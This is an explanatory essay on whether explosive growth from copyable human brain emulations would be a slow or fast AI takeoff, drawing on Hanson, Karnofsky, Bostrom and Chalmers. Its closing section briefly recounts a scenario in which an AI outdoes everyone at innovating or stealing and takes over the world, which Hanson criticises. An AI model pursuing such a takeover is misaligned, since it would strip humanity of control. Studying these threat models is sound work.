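# Whether explosive economic growth from human-level minds is a slow or a fast takeoff

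## How could human-level minds make an economy double every month?

In discussions of AI's future, a *takeoff* is the period in which advanced AI goes from having minor to overwhelming influence on the world. People disagree about how long it would last, partly because they measure different things. Those who use a capability-based definition measure how quickly AI's abilities grow, for instance the time from a machine as able as a person to a superintelligence, a mind far more able than any person. Those who use an output-based definition measure how quickly the growth of world output accelerates.

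Suppose engineers could copy human minds as easily as files, but no copy was smarter than the person it came from. World output might then double every month, even though no worker was smarter than the ablest people alive today. This scenario raises the question of whether such growth would count as a slow takeoff or a fast one.

### Workers who run on computers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that technicians will one day be able to scan a particular human brain and run a model of its cells and connections on a computer. This model, which he calls an *em* (short for brain emulation), would think and behave much as that person would. He also assumes that brains will still be so poorly understood that nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, which keeps the scenario at human level.

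Anyone with blank hardware can copy an em. The copy starts with the same memories and skills, then develops separately. Once you train one em as an accountant, you can have as many trained accountants as you have computers to run them on.

Ems can also think at different speeds. *Em speed* is how many times faster than a biological human an em thinks, so a kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at one-thousandth. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. A kilo-em then costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed, so the same money buys roughly the same amount of thinking at either speed. Economic growth depends on how many workers the economy can add, and how quickly. Hanson expects managers and programmers to be fast ems, but he lists the idea that em speed greatly raises growth among the myths about ems.

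Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists complete wiring maps only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. One of the people behind that report estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press) that doing so is decades away. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, which walks, cleans itself and eats on screen. But whole-brain fly models take only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from measurement, and predict or assume the rest (Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, 2026).

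### Factories that make workers

An economy produces things using labour and capital (machines, buildings, power stations and anything else people build to produce more). Labour limits growth today because it can't be increased as quickly as capital. If a factory owner wants to double her output, she can order more machines, which another factory may make within weeks. But a new worker takes about two decades to raise and train, and parents don't respond to factory staff shortages by having more children. If the owner keeps buying machines anyway, each one adds less output than the last because there are too few people to use them.

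If the factory makes computers that can run ems, each computer becomes a worker as soon as someone copies an em into it. Some of these workers design and build more factories, which make more computers and more ordinary machines. The number of workers now grows along with the number of machines, so extra machines no longer stand idle for lack of someone to run them. Each round of investment starts from a larger base and increases it by the same percentage as the round before.

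Economists call this an AK model, the name that Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives it. In its simplest form:

- Output is proportional to capital: *Y* = *AK*. Here *K* is the stock of everything that factories can build, em hardware included, and *A* is the output that one unit of that stock yields in a year.
- If people reinvest a share *s* of output, and nothing wears out, capital and output both grow at the rate *sA*.

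For output to double every month, *sA* has to be 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 a year. The economy's capital would have to produce more than eight times its own value in new capital every year. Today's capital produces far less. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, which is more than two years of the country's output. Even without the labour limit, monthly doubling therefore requires machinery that can reproduce very fast.

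How much growth speeds up depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Erdil and Besiroglu used a model with no technological progress to ask when growth would pass 30% a year, about ten times the pace of today's richest economies. They estimated that a machine worker would cost about $15,000 in hardware and energy if software could do human-level work with as much computation as a brain performs. At that price, growth passes 30% once society saves more than about a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done in the past.

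Hanson's earlier and deliberately cautious model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, raised growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, a doubling time of 18 months, which is still far from one month. Most of the increase comes from falling computer prices, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. Once machines do the work of people, that fall in price applies to labour's whole share of the economy. When he raised the shares of output that the model assigns to its inputs by 20%, and lowered general technical progress to keep the starting growth rate the same, the doubling time dropped below six months. Because such a small adjustment changes the result by a factor of three, the model can show that much faster growth is plausible but can't reliably predict the rate.

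### Karnofsky's Duplicator

Copying people can produce explosive growth even without computers. In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes a copy of the boy who steps into it. Karnofsky supposes that the machine works for anybody, any number of times, at some cost per copy. The copies are adults with the original's memories and abilities, and they think no faster or better than the original.

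His argument depends on a feedback loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, and more output can support more people, who have more ideas. In his toy illustration, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles production, which brings it to eight units, enough for eight people. Ideas are harder to find in the next round, so each of the eight people has one that raises production by only half. Because these eight increases compound, production still grows from eight units to about 205.

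Karnofsky thinks something like this loop drove the long historical acceleration of economic growth. The loop broke when people grew richer and began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. A Duplicator would restore it, because making another adult would take resources but hardly any time.

A second numerical example shows how ordinary explosive growth could look at first. A hundred people make 100 units of output. Every ten units are enough to make one duplicate person, and the year's new ideas raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, which is fast growth but not extraordinary. Some years later, the figures become too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet to hold. If population instead grows at a constant percentage, the spreadsheet can run for about a thousand years before that happens.

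Karnofsky concludes that an economy with a Duplicator "could double in size every year or month" until it ran into physical limits. This depends on population growing faster than new ideas get harder to find, and he acknowledges an open debate about whether past growth followed the accelerating pattern. Hanson argues that innovation matters less to ems than to us because their economy can grow by adding hardware and copies. Growth keeps accelerating in Karnofsky's scenario, while in Hanson's it jumps to a new steady pace. Both scenarios rely on a sudden, very large increase in the number of ordinary people. Karnofsky later combined the two ideas in a sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, which treats people in software as a Duplicator that runs on a computer.

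### Hanson's baseline in numbers

In Hanson's baseline scenario, the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Output doubles every month or so ("every few weeks" in his book's summary), and the whole era lasts a year or two of ordinary time. Most ems are copies of the thousand or so most productive people scanned. Because anyone can make another copy, competition pushes wages down to within a small multiple of the hardware cost. Biological humans live comfortably on the margins of the economy.

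An economy that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/*T* each year. One that doubles every month doubles twelve times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096.

| Doubling time | Output after one year (today = 1) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (roughly the industrial economy) | 1.047 | 4.7% |
| 2.6 years (Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for "explosive") | 1.3 | 30% |
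| 18 months (Hanson's cautious model) | 1.59 | 59% |
| 1 year | 2 | 100% |
| 1 month (Hanson's baseline) | 4,096 | 409,500% |
| 3 weeks | about 170,000 | about 17 million % |

(Hanson's 45% is the rate at any instant. Compounded over a full year it comes to nearly 60%, which is why the table has the higher figure.)

When the doubling time is short, small changes in it greatly affect how large the economy becomes. Starting from the same size, an economy that doubled every three weeks would be about 40 times larger after one year than one that doubled every month. If monthly doubling continued for two years, output would be almost 17 million times larger than at the start.

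### How firm is the monthly figure?

Hanson's estimate of monthly doubling assumes that brain emulations arrive, that they are cheap, and that they work in competitive, lightly regulated markets. He bases the speed on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new goods, and on a trend in past growth. According to Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), each major economic era so far has been followed by one that grew over a hundred times faster, and a hundredfold increase in growth from a 15-year doubling time would shorten it to just under two months.

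Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, wrote in a 2016 Econlib post that the world economy will never double in a year, much less in a month, whatever happens with AI, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He added that Hanson's claim is extraordinary and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs.

"Never" is a strong claim, and Caplan lists kinds of bottleneck without saying which one would hold the economy back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in the comments which part of the infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. The question is fair, but it leaves out political and social obstacles, and it is about doubling in a year, while Hanson claims the economy could double every month.

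Caplan's complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because three past eras give only two jumps from which to draw a trend. The factory estimate is more concrete, but a workshop that can make its own weight in machinery within weeks shows only that workshops can multiply that fast. Mines, chip plants and power lines would have to grow as quickly, and whichever essential part is slowest to copy will limit the growth of the rest.

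More recent work on this physical side allows for Hanson's figure but doesn't make it the obvious starting point. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* holds that the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. However, its appendix tentatively estimates a doubling time of around a year for robots that build more robots using today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most economists expect far less from AI, a few percentage points of growth at best. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose view falls somewhere between these, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and think high confidence is unwarranted. By explosive they mean growth of 30% a year, which is much slower than Hanson's monthly doubling.

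Monthly doubling is therefore best read as what could happen if copying removed the labour limit and no other limit replaced it. But the puzzle does not depend on the exact figure, because an economy that doubled every year, the slower of Karnofsky's two paces, would double about fifteen times as fast as the industrial economy, and its workers could still be no smarter than we are.

### Why the label matters

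If an economy doubles every month, a law that takes a parliament a year to pass will take effect in an economy 4,096 times the size of the one it was drafted for. The workers in that economy would have familiar, human minds, but they would experience far more than a year while the bill was being passed. This takeoff could correctly be called slow because it involves no superintelligence. But people usually take "slow takeoff" to mean that there will be time to notice what is happening, argue about it and change course, and legislators would be wrong to assume that here.

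## Why would the same growth look slow to the emulated workers?

A parliament that takes a year over a bill takes a year of *clock time*, the time that ordinary clocks measure and biological humans live by. A kilo-em in the same country lives through a thousand years before the vote. Those thousand years are *subjective time*, which is clock time multiplied by em speed. The time an economy takes to double converts in the same way:

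subjective doubling time = clock doubling time × em speed

If output doubles every month, a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, experiences 1,000 months, or about 83 years, between doublings. To that em, the economy grows by about 0.8% a year. The perceived growth rate would be very different for ems running at other speeds.

| Em speed (human = 1) | Subjective time per doubling | Growth per subjective year |
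|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 409,500% |
| 10 | 10 months | 130% |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 0.0008% |

Most ems would experience this growth as slower than we experience ours, because they run so much faster than we do. An em sees growth at today's pace only if its speed exactly offsets the difference between its economy's growth rate and ours. If the em economy doubles every month and today's doubles every 15 years, that speed is 15 × 12, or 180 times human speed. If today's economy instead grows 3% a year, it doubles in a little over 23 years, and the matching speed is about 280 times human speed. On either figure, a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, sees less than a third of today's growth, and Hanson writes that the growth "looks slow" to typical ems. At a steady 15-year doubling, a person who lives to eighty sees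 world output grow about fortyfold, while a kilo-em can live eighty subjective years without seeing it double once.

In Angle Journal, Hanson estimates that the farming economy doubled about every thousand years, and the forager economy before it about every 250,000 years. To a kilo-em, the economy therefore seems to grow faster than it did to a medieval peasant, but much more slowly than ours does to us. An em would have to run at 12,000 times human speed to see growth as slow as the farming era's.

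Ems in the same city could also disagree about how fast things were changing. Hanson expects ems to cluster into speed classes, each about eight times faster than the one below, so the classes on either side of the kilo-ems would run at roughly 125 and 8,000 times human speed. Ems in the slower class would see output double every ten subjective years, a little faster than it does today, and those in the faster class every 670. An em retired to one-thousandth of human speed would see it double every 44 subjective minutes.

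### Choosing a speed to suit a career

Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double, because what they learned at the start would then still be useful at the end.

Consider an em who runs at human speed and spends four years training as an engineer. The economy doubles 48 times before the course is over, and the factories described in the first lectures have probably gone. A kilo-em finishes the same course in a day and a half of clock time, while output rises by about 3%. Hanson puts the dividing line at about 1,000 times human speed, below which jobs change before careers end. (A full century fits into a month only at 1,200 times human speed, but his figures are round ones.)

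If typical ems choose their speed so that a doubling lasts about a career, growth will look slow to them however fast the economy grows in calendar time. Suppose Hanson is wrong about monthly doubling and output doubles only once a year. Ems could then run at 100 times human speed, and each doubling would still take a subjective century.

Copying weakens this argument a little, because it makes retraining much cheaper than it is for humans. But training still takes as long, and a skill that goes out of date during training is useless to every copy. A stronger objection is that an economy can double by adding more of the same machines and kinds of worker. Jobs might then change less with each doubling than they do now, and ems could run more slowly without losing the value of their training.

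Ems also have a reason not to run too fast. They can hold a normal meeting in virtual reality only if signals travel between them in less than their reaction time, and Hanson calculates that kilo-ems have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to do this. A signal at the speed of light makes that round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. Mega-ems, at a million times human speed, would have to stay within 15 metres.

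A kilo-em therefore runs at about the highest speed that still lets it talk to anyone across a large city, which is also about the lowest speed that lets it finish a career before the job changes. These two limits coincide only if output doubles about every month. If output doubled every week, an em would have to run at about 5,200 times human speed to fit a century-long career into one doubling, and its colleagues would have to be within three kilometres. Ems who stayed at 1,000 times human speed to keep in touch with the rest of the city would see output double every 19 years of their own time. Growth would look familiar to them, and they would have to retrain about as often as we do.

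### Why speed adds little growth

Even if ems think a thousand times faster than we do, Hanson thinks their speed has little to do with why their economy grows so quickly, because faster ems cost more to run.

In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) compares the cost of two emulations, one running twice as fast as the other. The faster one needs about twice as much computing hardware, but both need about the same amount of memory to store the contents of a brain. Doubling the speed therefore roughly doubles the cost, as long as computing makes up most of it. When an emulation is so slow that memory is its main expense, slowing it further saves almost nothing. Using Grace's figures, Hanson estimated that this happens somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, far below the speed of any working emulation.

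A firm that rents hardware for a thousand engineers at human speed could therefore use it to run one engineer at a thousand times human speed (a kilo-em), but it would get no more thinking for its money. Em speed doesn't appear in the AK model's growth rate, *sA*, so it can raise growth only by increasing *A*, the productivity of capital.

Replacing a thousand engineers with one who runs a thousand times faster might speed up growth to some extent. The fast engineer doesn't have to explain the design to 999 colleagues, and a project whose steps must follow one another will finish sooner. Hanson accepts that fast ems can coordinate more tasks, but he thinks minds become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, so the lone engineer would be past its best within months of clock time. If the right mix of speeds got 20% more output from the same capital, growth would be 20% faster, which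 is useful but tiny compared with a thousandfold increase in speed.

In Angle Journal, Hanson bases his case for monthly doubling on factories that make workers, and doesn't mention em speed. *The Age of Em* gives more reasons for fast growth, some of which Caplan reproduces in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It. For instance, firms could copy a whole productive team and use it to displace less productive rivals. That would work just as well if the team ran at human speed.

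Caplan agrees about the teams but still expects only a few extra percentage points of growth a year. If he is right and growth rises to, say, 6%, output will double about every 12 years. An em could then experience a century during one doubling by running at little more than eight times human speed, and Hanson's argument about careers would give it no reason to run faster.

Estimates of what fast ems could achieve sometimes omit the cost of running them. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a calculation in which a million outstanding AI researchers each run at a million times human speed and finish three centuries' work in a tenth of a second. But these researchers would cost at least as much as a trillion ems running at human speed, and the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them.

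### When faster minds build faster computers

Running an em at twice the speed costs twice as much only while the hardware stays the same. Ems could design better hardware, use it to run faster for the same money, and so design the next generation sooner. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion*. He credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) and quotes Yudkowsky's short version from 1996.

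The argument starts from the fact that computer speeds have doubled at regular intervals, say every two years. Suppose machine minds take over the design work, starting at human speed. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, and therefore their own. The next doubling takes another two years of work, but they now do that much work in one year of clock time. The doubling after that takes six months. In years of clock time, the series is:

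2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4

The total never passes four years, because each new term covers half of what is left. When the designers reach a given speed, the clock time remaining is four years divided by that speed. They reach 1,000 times human speed about a day and a half before the four years are up, and a million times human speed about two minutes before. Mathematically, their speed becomes infinite at four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would prevent this, but he thinks minds might still far exceed human speed in a relatively short time.

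Every doubling would take the designers two years of work, just as the first did, so they would see nothing explosive. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that if you speed up a virtual world and its inhabitants together, the inhabitants can't detect the change from inside. If they can observe the real world, they see it slow down.

Hanson's scenario and the speed explosion both obey the formula at the start of this section, but they hold different parts of it fixed. In the speed explosion, a doubling always takes two subjective years, so the clock time shrinks as the designers get faster. In Hanson's scenario, factories take about a month of clock time to double output, so the subjective time stretches as ems get faster. (What doubles is different too, since the speed explosion is about computers and Hanson's figure is about the whole economy.)

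Hanson rejects the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of subjective work. In a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson (1996) asked for a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) claimed that hardware improvement had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it. He had no figures and asked whether anyone else did, but if he was right, each doubling had been taking more work than the one before.

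The timing depends heavily on how much additional research work speeds up progress. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that in some measured cases, research progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, and he thinks making researchers faster has limited benefits too. If the square root also applies to speed, each interval in the series is about 71% as long as the last, instead of half as long. The intervals then add up to about 6.8 years, so the explosion still happens, but later.

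A speed explosion requires the designers' speed to grow faster than the difficulty of their work. If each doubling of computer speed makes the designers twice as fast but the next doubling takes twice as much work, every doubling will still take two years of clock time, which is the steady pace that the argument started from. Hanson's observation about hardware is some evidence that difficulty keeps up, but it comes from a period when the number of designers was growing and their minds were no faster than before.

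In a same-day reply to Hanson's 1998 post, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series of doublings an illustration of positive feedback and said it wasn't plausible as an actual scenario. One reason he gave was that nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. But he believed that once technology could speed up minds, progress would no longer follow the human curve.

Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan (1998), objected that chip designers were already using computers to lay out and simulate new chips, so the two-year figure never measured the pace of unaided minds. Faster computers were therefore already helping to design their successors, and the result had been steady doubling rather than an explosion. Yudkowsky later made a compatible argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that if Intel's engineers had to go back to computers from 1998, their progress wouldn't slow to anything like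 its 1998 rate. But better computers speed up only part of an engineer's work, while a faster emulation would speed up the engineer, so neither example settles what would happen with ems.

### Waiting for the factory

The series also leaves out the time it takes to build anything. Each new generation of chips might need a month of clock time in the factory, however quickly the designers think.

| Doubling | Designers' speed (human = 1) | Clock time for design alone | Clock time with a month of building |
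|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 24 months | 25 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 12 months | 13 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 5th | 16 | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 10th | 512 | 1.4 days | 1 month and 1.4 days |

By the tenth doubling, the designers spend two subjective years on their drawings and then wait another 43 for the chips. From then on, their speed doubles about once a month. This is ordinary exponential growth at a pace the factory sets, so there is no longer a date at which their speed becomes infinite. The designers would presumably use the wait to work on faster factories as well, which might shorten the doubling time. But they could test a new production line only by building and running it, which would also take clock time.

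Transport would feel just as slow to a kilo-em. A half-hour drive would last three subjective weeks, and a ten-hour flight more than a year. Ems can avoid much of this by meeting in virtual reality or by sending a mind as data to hardware elsewhere, but steel and concrete would still have to be physically moved. Hanson expects the delays to encourage very local production and discourage space travel.

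Many experiments have the same problem. A four-month field trial of a new crop would last more than 300 subjective years for a kilo-em. Testing whether a battery still works after two years of normal use would take two thousand subjective years, unless someone finds a reliable way to age the battery faster.

Small machines can make up some of the difference because they can move faster than large ones. Hanson calculates that a body that felt natural to a kilo-em would be only about a millimetre tall, so ems with robot bodies could do delicate work at roughly their own pace. He also expects research that depends only moderately on physical processes to slow only modestly, because people could compensate by spending more on it. In a crop trial, for example, they could plant a hundred varieties at once instead of one after another, although each harvest would still take just as long.

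Speed might do more to ease the political and social bottlenecks that Caplan thinks would rule out such growth. Elias Hakansson, commenting on Caplan's Econlib post, replied that em politics, communication and organisation would also run at a thousand times human speed, or at whatever speed made economic sense. That is a reasonable answer where ems deal only with one another, but a kilo-em who needed a permit from a human official would wait almost three subjective years if the office took 24 hours to reply.

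## Is it slow or fast if we measure what individual minds can do?

If takeoff means a rise in what individual minds can do, then whether ems (emulated human brains) are cleverer than humans matters more than how often the economy doubles. An em who runs fast enough to experience three years while waiting for a permit may still be no cleverer than the human official who issues it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known definition of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures how long the most advanced machine intelligence takes to get from the *human baseline* to *strong superintelligence*. At the human baseline, it has the abilities of a representative adult with the information and tools of a developed country. It then reaches the *civilisation baseline* when it matches the combined intellect of all humanity. Takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, which has to be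 "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom fixes both baselines at roughly their 2014 level, so later improvements in human abilities don't change the target.

He then sorts takeoffs by how long the climb lasts:

- *Fast* takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People can do almost nothing that they haven't prepared in advance.
- *Moderate* takeoff lasts months or years. Governments can use the institutions they already have, but they can't build new ones in time.
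- *Slow* takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one approach after another.

Bostrom calls a mind superintelligent if it thinks far better than we do, or just far faster, and he also applies the word to a very large group of ordinary minds working together. Whether Hanson's ems count as superintelligent depends on which of these three criteria we use.

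### Better minds

A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom means a gap at least as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees. The ems in Hanson's baseline are copies of the thousand or so most productive people, so they are more capable than a representative adult but still within the human range.

If we measure the quality of individual minds, we start timing the takeoff when the first em works. Output could grow 4,096-fold over the next year and the line on Bostrom's graph would stay flat, because none of the minds behind that growth would think better than people already do. It would be odd to call this a slow takeoff, since the line hasn't started to rise.

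The quality of individual minds might matter a great deal in practice. Bostrom suspects that some problems are out of reach for any number of ordinary minds. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have equaled *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote. Such problems have so many interlocking parts that nobody can divide them up and check the pieces separately. If some important scientific problems are like this, an em economy could become enormous and still fail to solve them.

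All this depends on Hanson's assumption that nobody can usefully redesign an em. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort that goes into making a system smarter, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Ems could supply a huge and growing amount of this effort, so their quality would stay flat only if recalcitrance were extremely high.

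Bostrom thinks emulated human minds, or ems, might be easy to improve at first. Making the first em could take hundreds of scanning machines, but improving it would be mostly a software problem. Programmers could, for example, add neurons to one part of the cortex and see what happened. Bostrom expects the easy gains to run out eventually, but a few of them might be enough to make the best ems more capable than the best humans. The scenario would then no longer be about human-level minds.

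### Faster minds, and more of them

A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. On this reading, superintelligence arrives with the first kilo-em.

The first em may not be like that. The economist James Miller guessed that it might run on billions of dollars' worth of hardware and still need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. His guess appeared in a guest post during Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog debate about takeoff, which is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

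Even a kilo-em is far from *strong* superintelligence. It does as much thinking as a thousand people, but Bostrom's takeoff ends at a level vastly beyond all of humanity combined. A single em would have to run at far more than 7 billion times human speed to reach that level, so it's easier to make more ems.

A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom counts a firm, a country, and even humankind as a whole as systems. If an em economy has 10 billion kilo-ems, together they do as much thinking as 10 trillion people, about 1,400 times the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2014.

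Bostrom doesn't say what multiple would count as "vastly greater", but he gives examples. A 50% rise in world population would fall far short. MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with a million times our population and the same communications technology, would qualify. He also notes that the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that on this basis alone we could be said to be approaching superintelligence by the standards of that time. Ten billion kilo-ems would also be about a thousandfold jump, which falls between his first two examples.

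The table shows how long the jump would take if the number of ems doubled every month along with output.

| Kilo-ems | Thinking equivalent to | Multiple of humanity in 2014 | Months after matching humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 7 billion people | 1 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 7 trillion people | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion people | 1,400 | 10.5 |
| 7 trillion (MegaEarth's equal) | 7 quadrillion people | 1 million | 20 |

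Headcounts can understate what ems would achieve. Bostrom supposes that one Newton or Einstein is born for every 10 billion people, which gives MegaEarth 700,000 of them. If one in every 10,000 of our kilo-ems were a copy of such a person, there would be a million copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than the original.

But headcounts can also overstate how much a population of minds can achieve. If 10 trillion minds were all copies of a thousand people, they would have fewer perspectives than 10 trillion different people, and extra thinkers often duplicate each other's work. If progress grows with the square root of the amount of thinking, as Hanson reports for some research, 1,400 times the thinking yields only about 37 times the progress.

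Thirty-seven times the research progress of the whole present-day world would still be far beyond anything humanity can manage now. 10 billion kilo-ems seem to meet Bostrom's wording, or to come close enough that the difference wouldn't change anyone's plans. They would reach that level about ten months after matching humanity, which makes the takeoff moderate.

The takeoff could also be much quicker than the table suggests. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected that once an emulation worked, engineers would easily reduce the computation it needed by several orders of magnitude, because the first version would probably copy far more detail than necessary. A thousandfold reduction would let the computers that ran 7 million kilo-ems run 7 billion. If engineers achieved this in three weeks, the ten months in the table would shrink to three weeks, and no new factories would be needed.

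### How long until something smarter arrives?

By quality, takeoff has to wait until somebody builds a mind that is better than a human one. That would probably be a *de novo AI*, meaning one that engineers build or train without copying a brain. Many of Hanson's critics expect it to appear within hours of the first ems, which would make the em economy too brief to be worth studying. His reply, an argument for a long age of em, goes as follows:

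1. At its past rate of progress, de novo AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Call it three.
2. At today's 15-year doubling time, three centuries is 20 doublings.
3. Output doubles mainly because of innovation across the whole economy. If AI research keeps pace with other fields, it advances by the same amount in each doubling, however long the doubling takes.
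4. If ems arrive when de novo AI is halfway there, ten doublings remain. At one a month, they take ten months.

Hanson counts these ten months as at least ten subjective centuries, with one em career per doubling. A kilo-em would experience about 830 years. The age would therefore be long for ems, with plenty of time for their civilisation to change beyond recognition. In calendar time, which Bostrom uses, it would be a moderate takeoff, and a rather short one. It would end with de novo AI that only matches people, so a quality superintelligence would take longer still.

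The first step now looks by far the weakest. De novo AI has advanced far faster than Hanson's estimate implied, while the most advanced brain emulations are still of flies. If de novo AI comes first, the em age may never happen.

However, the rest of the argument doesn't depend on his estimate. Work that would have taken 15 years at the old pace takes one month. If ems arrived when de novo AI was 30 years away at the old pace, the wait would be two months. If it was five years away, the wait would be ten days, which is a fast takeoff or very near it.

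Hanson's critics also think that ems would speed up AI research far more than other work. Carl Shulman, another guest in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours of clock time, then splitting into a million copies that each ran at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether Hanson would really be unable to build a superhuman AI in a month. In that month, the copies would do about 83 million years of work.

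Besides the cost of running so many fast minds, Hanson raises several objections to this kind of calculation:

- Fast ems would speed up every field that doesn't have to wait for physical processes, so AI wouldn't pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, and about as many doublings would still remain.
- Most useful innovation comes from outside formal research.
- Adding researchers brings diminishing returns. If it didn't, countries that spent more on research should grow much faster, and Hanson sees little sign that they do.

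An example shows how much depends on those diminishing returns. Suppose that when ems first match humanity's 7 billion people, 1% of their thinking goes into AI research. That is 70,000 kilo-ems doing the work of 70 million people. The critics Hanson answers put the past AI workforce at about a thousand people, so the new workforce could do about 70,000 times as much work.

If progress rises in proportion to research effort, the remaining 150 years of work takes about 19 hours. If it rises with the square root of effort, research goes about 265 times faster and the work takes nearly seven months, or half that if the team grows along with the economy. Bostrom would call 19 hours fast and seven months moderate. Hanson's ten months therefore requires either returns that diminish more steeply than the square root or an economy that spends less than 1% of its effort on what might be the most valuable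 invention in history.

Hanson considers one more shortcut, that ems would let AI researchers look inside a working brain and experiment on it. He compares this to learning to program by reading somebody else's tangled code, and doubts that it would make AI research even twice as fast. If it did, five doublings would remain instead of ten. But if half of the em economy's growth came from making more ems, each step of innovation would take two doublings, and 20 would remain. His range is therefore roughly five to 20 months, all of which counts as a moderate takeoff.

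### Would emulation make the takeoff slower?

Some people would prefer brain emulation to come before de novo AI because they expect that order to lead to a slower takeoff. Bostrom finds it unclear why it would, but suggests two possible reasons.

One is that there might be less *hardware overhang*, which is existing computing power that the crucial software can use as soon as it arrives. A brain emulation needs more computing power than a well-designed AI of the same ability, so less would be left for extra copies. Bostrom's own discussion of recalcitrance weakens this point. If brain scanning is the last technology to be ready and computers are already plentiful, the developers may have paid little attention to efficiency. The efficiency gains that Hanson expects would then have the same effect as an overhang.

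His other suggestion is that a de novo AI could absorb all the available computing power into one giant intellect, while ems would pull ahead of humanity only in speed and numbers. This is a good reason to expect the quality of minds to rise more slowly with ems. It doesn't make the whole takeoff slower, because an advantage in numbers is what lets Hanson's economy double every month.

We would also still have to deal with de novo AI after emulation. Bostrom thinks mature AI would make ems obsolete, except as a way to preserve particular people, so a world that began with ems would go through two transitions, first to ems and then to AI. Hanson's ten months is his estimate of the time between them.

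Bostrom expects the later transition to AI to be less explosive than it would be without ems, because fast and numerous ems would be closer to the AI's abilities than we are. He doesn't give this closeness much weight, since an AI might still be far ahead of them. Ems could also use the time before the transition to work on AI safety.

Bostrom warns, though, that work on ems could teach engineers enough to build a brain-inspired AI before any full emulation worked. Hanson, by contrast, thinks brains are too tangled to learn much from. The history of AI supports Bostrom's view, since artificial neurons and reinforcement learning (training by reward) both began as loose borrowings from neuroscience and psychology, and nobody had to map a human brain first.

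### Could one project outgrow the rest of the world?

So far we have assumed that the whole em economy grows together. In a *local takeoff*, one project outgrows the rest of the world combined. Whether a takeoff is local or global depends on who shares in the growth, so a local takeoff could be faster or slower than a global one.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's account of how advocates picture an intelligence explosion. A small team discovers a powerful new design for an AI, which then finds more improvements. Soon the AI is better than everyone else combined at innovating or stealing, and it takes over the world within days to months. Hanson thinks this sounds like a comic-book supervillain's plot. He gives fifteen arguments against it, including that the overall design of AI systems has mattered only modestly in sixty years of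 research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

Those arguments don't settle what would happen with ems, because nobody in Hanson's scenario redesigns a mind. A leading em project would need some other advantage over its rivals. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Shulman proposes that this advantage could come from copying.

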